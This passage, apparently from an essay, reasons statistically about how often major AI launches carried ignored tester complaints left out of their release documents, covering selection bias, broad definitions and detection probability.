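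After a public failure, reporters and lawyers search for people who expected it. Suppose that 5 of 60 launches fail badly and that searches find an ignored complaint behind 4 of them. If equally thorough searches of the other 55 launches would find complaints behind 44, the rate would be 80 per cent in both groups, and complaints would not have helped predict failure. If they would find complaints behind only 5, complaints would have been strong predictors. Nobody has searched the launches without public failures, so the known cases can't show which situation is closer to the truth.

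Searching only after failures makes the known count too low, because complaints about the 55 quiet launches are never counted. It can also add doubtful cases, in which a complaint resembles the scandal only by chance.

The estimate can also be too high if the definition is too broad. Large launches can involve more than 100 testers. If each of 100 testers had only a 3 per cent chance of making an accurate complaint that the documents left out, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Almost every major launch would then have an undisclosed warning, but mostly about things like an irritating turn of phrase. The goblins in GPT-5.5 are already almost that minor. A rate near 100 per cent on this definition would reflect the number of testers more than the honesty of developers.

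Nobody knows the size of either error, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. The counts support a minimum of about 1 to 7 per cent of major launches, based on one case among 120 launches under the strict definition and four among 60 under the loose one. The true share is probably higher, since faults that users can't easily notice are the least likely to be investigated. Estimating how much higher would require the probability that a case is detected, which can't be determined from the available evidence. The 13 and 67 per cent in the worked example therefore shouldn't be quoted as findings.

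There is no confirmed case yet of the kind of undisclosed warning most people have in mind, a precise report of a serious fault that reached whoever approved the launch. The formula therefore gives zero for any detection probability, but that is no reason to believe that no such warning has ever gone undisclosed.
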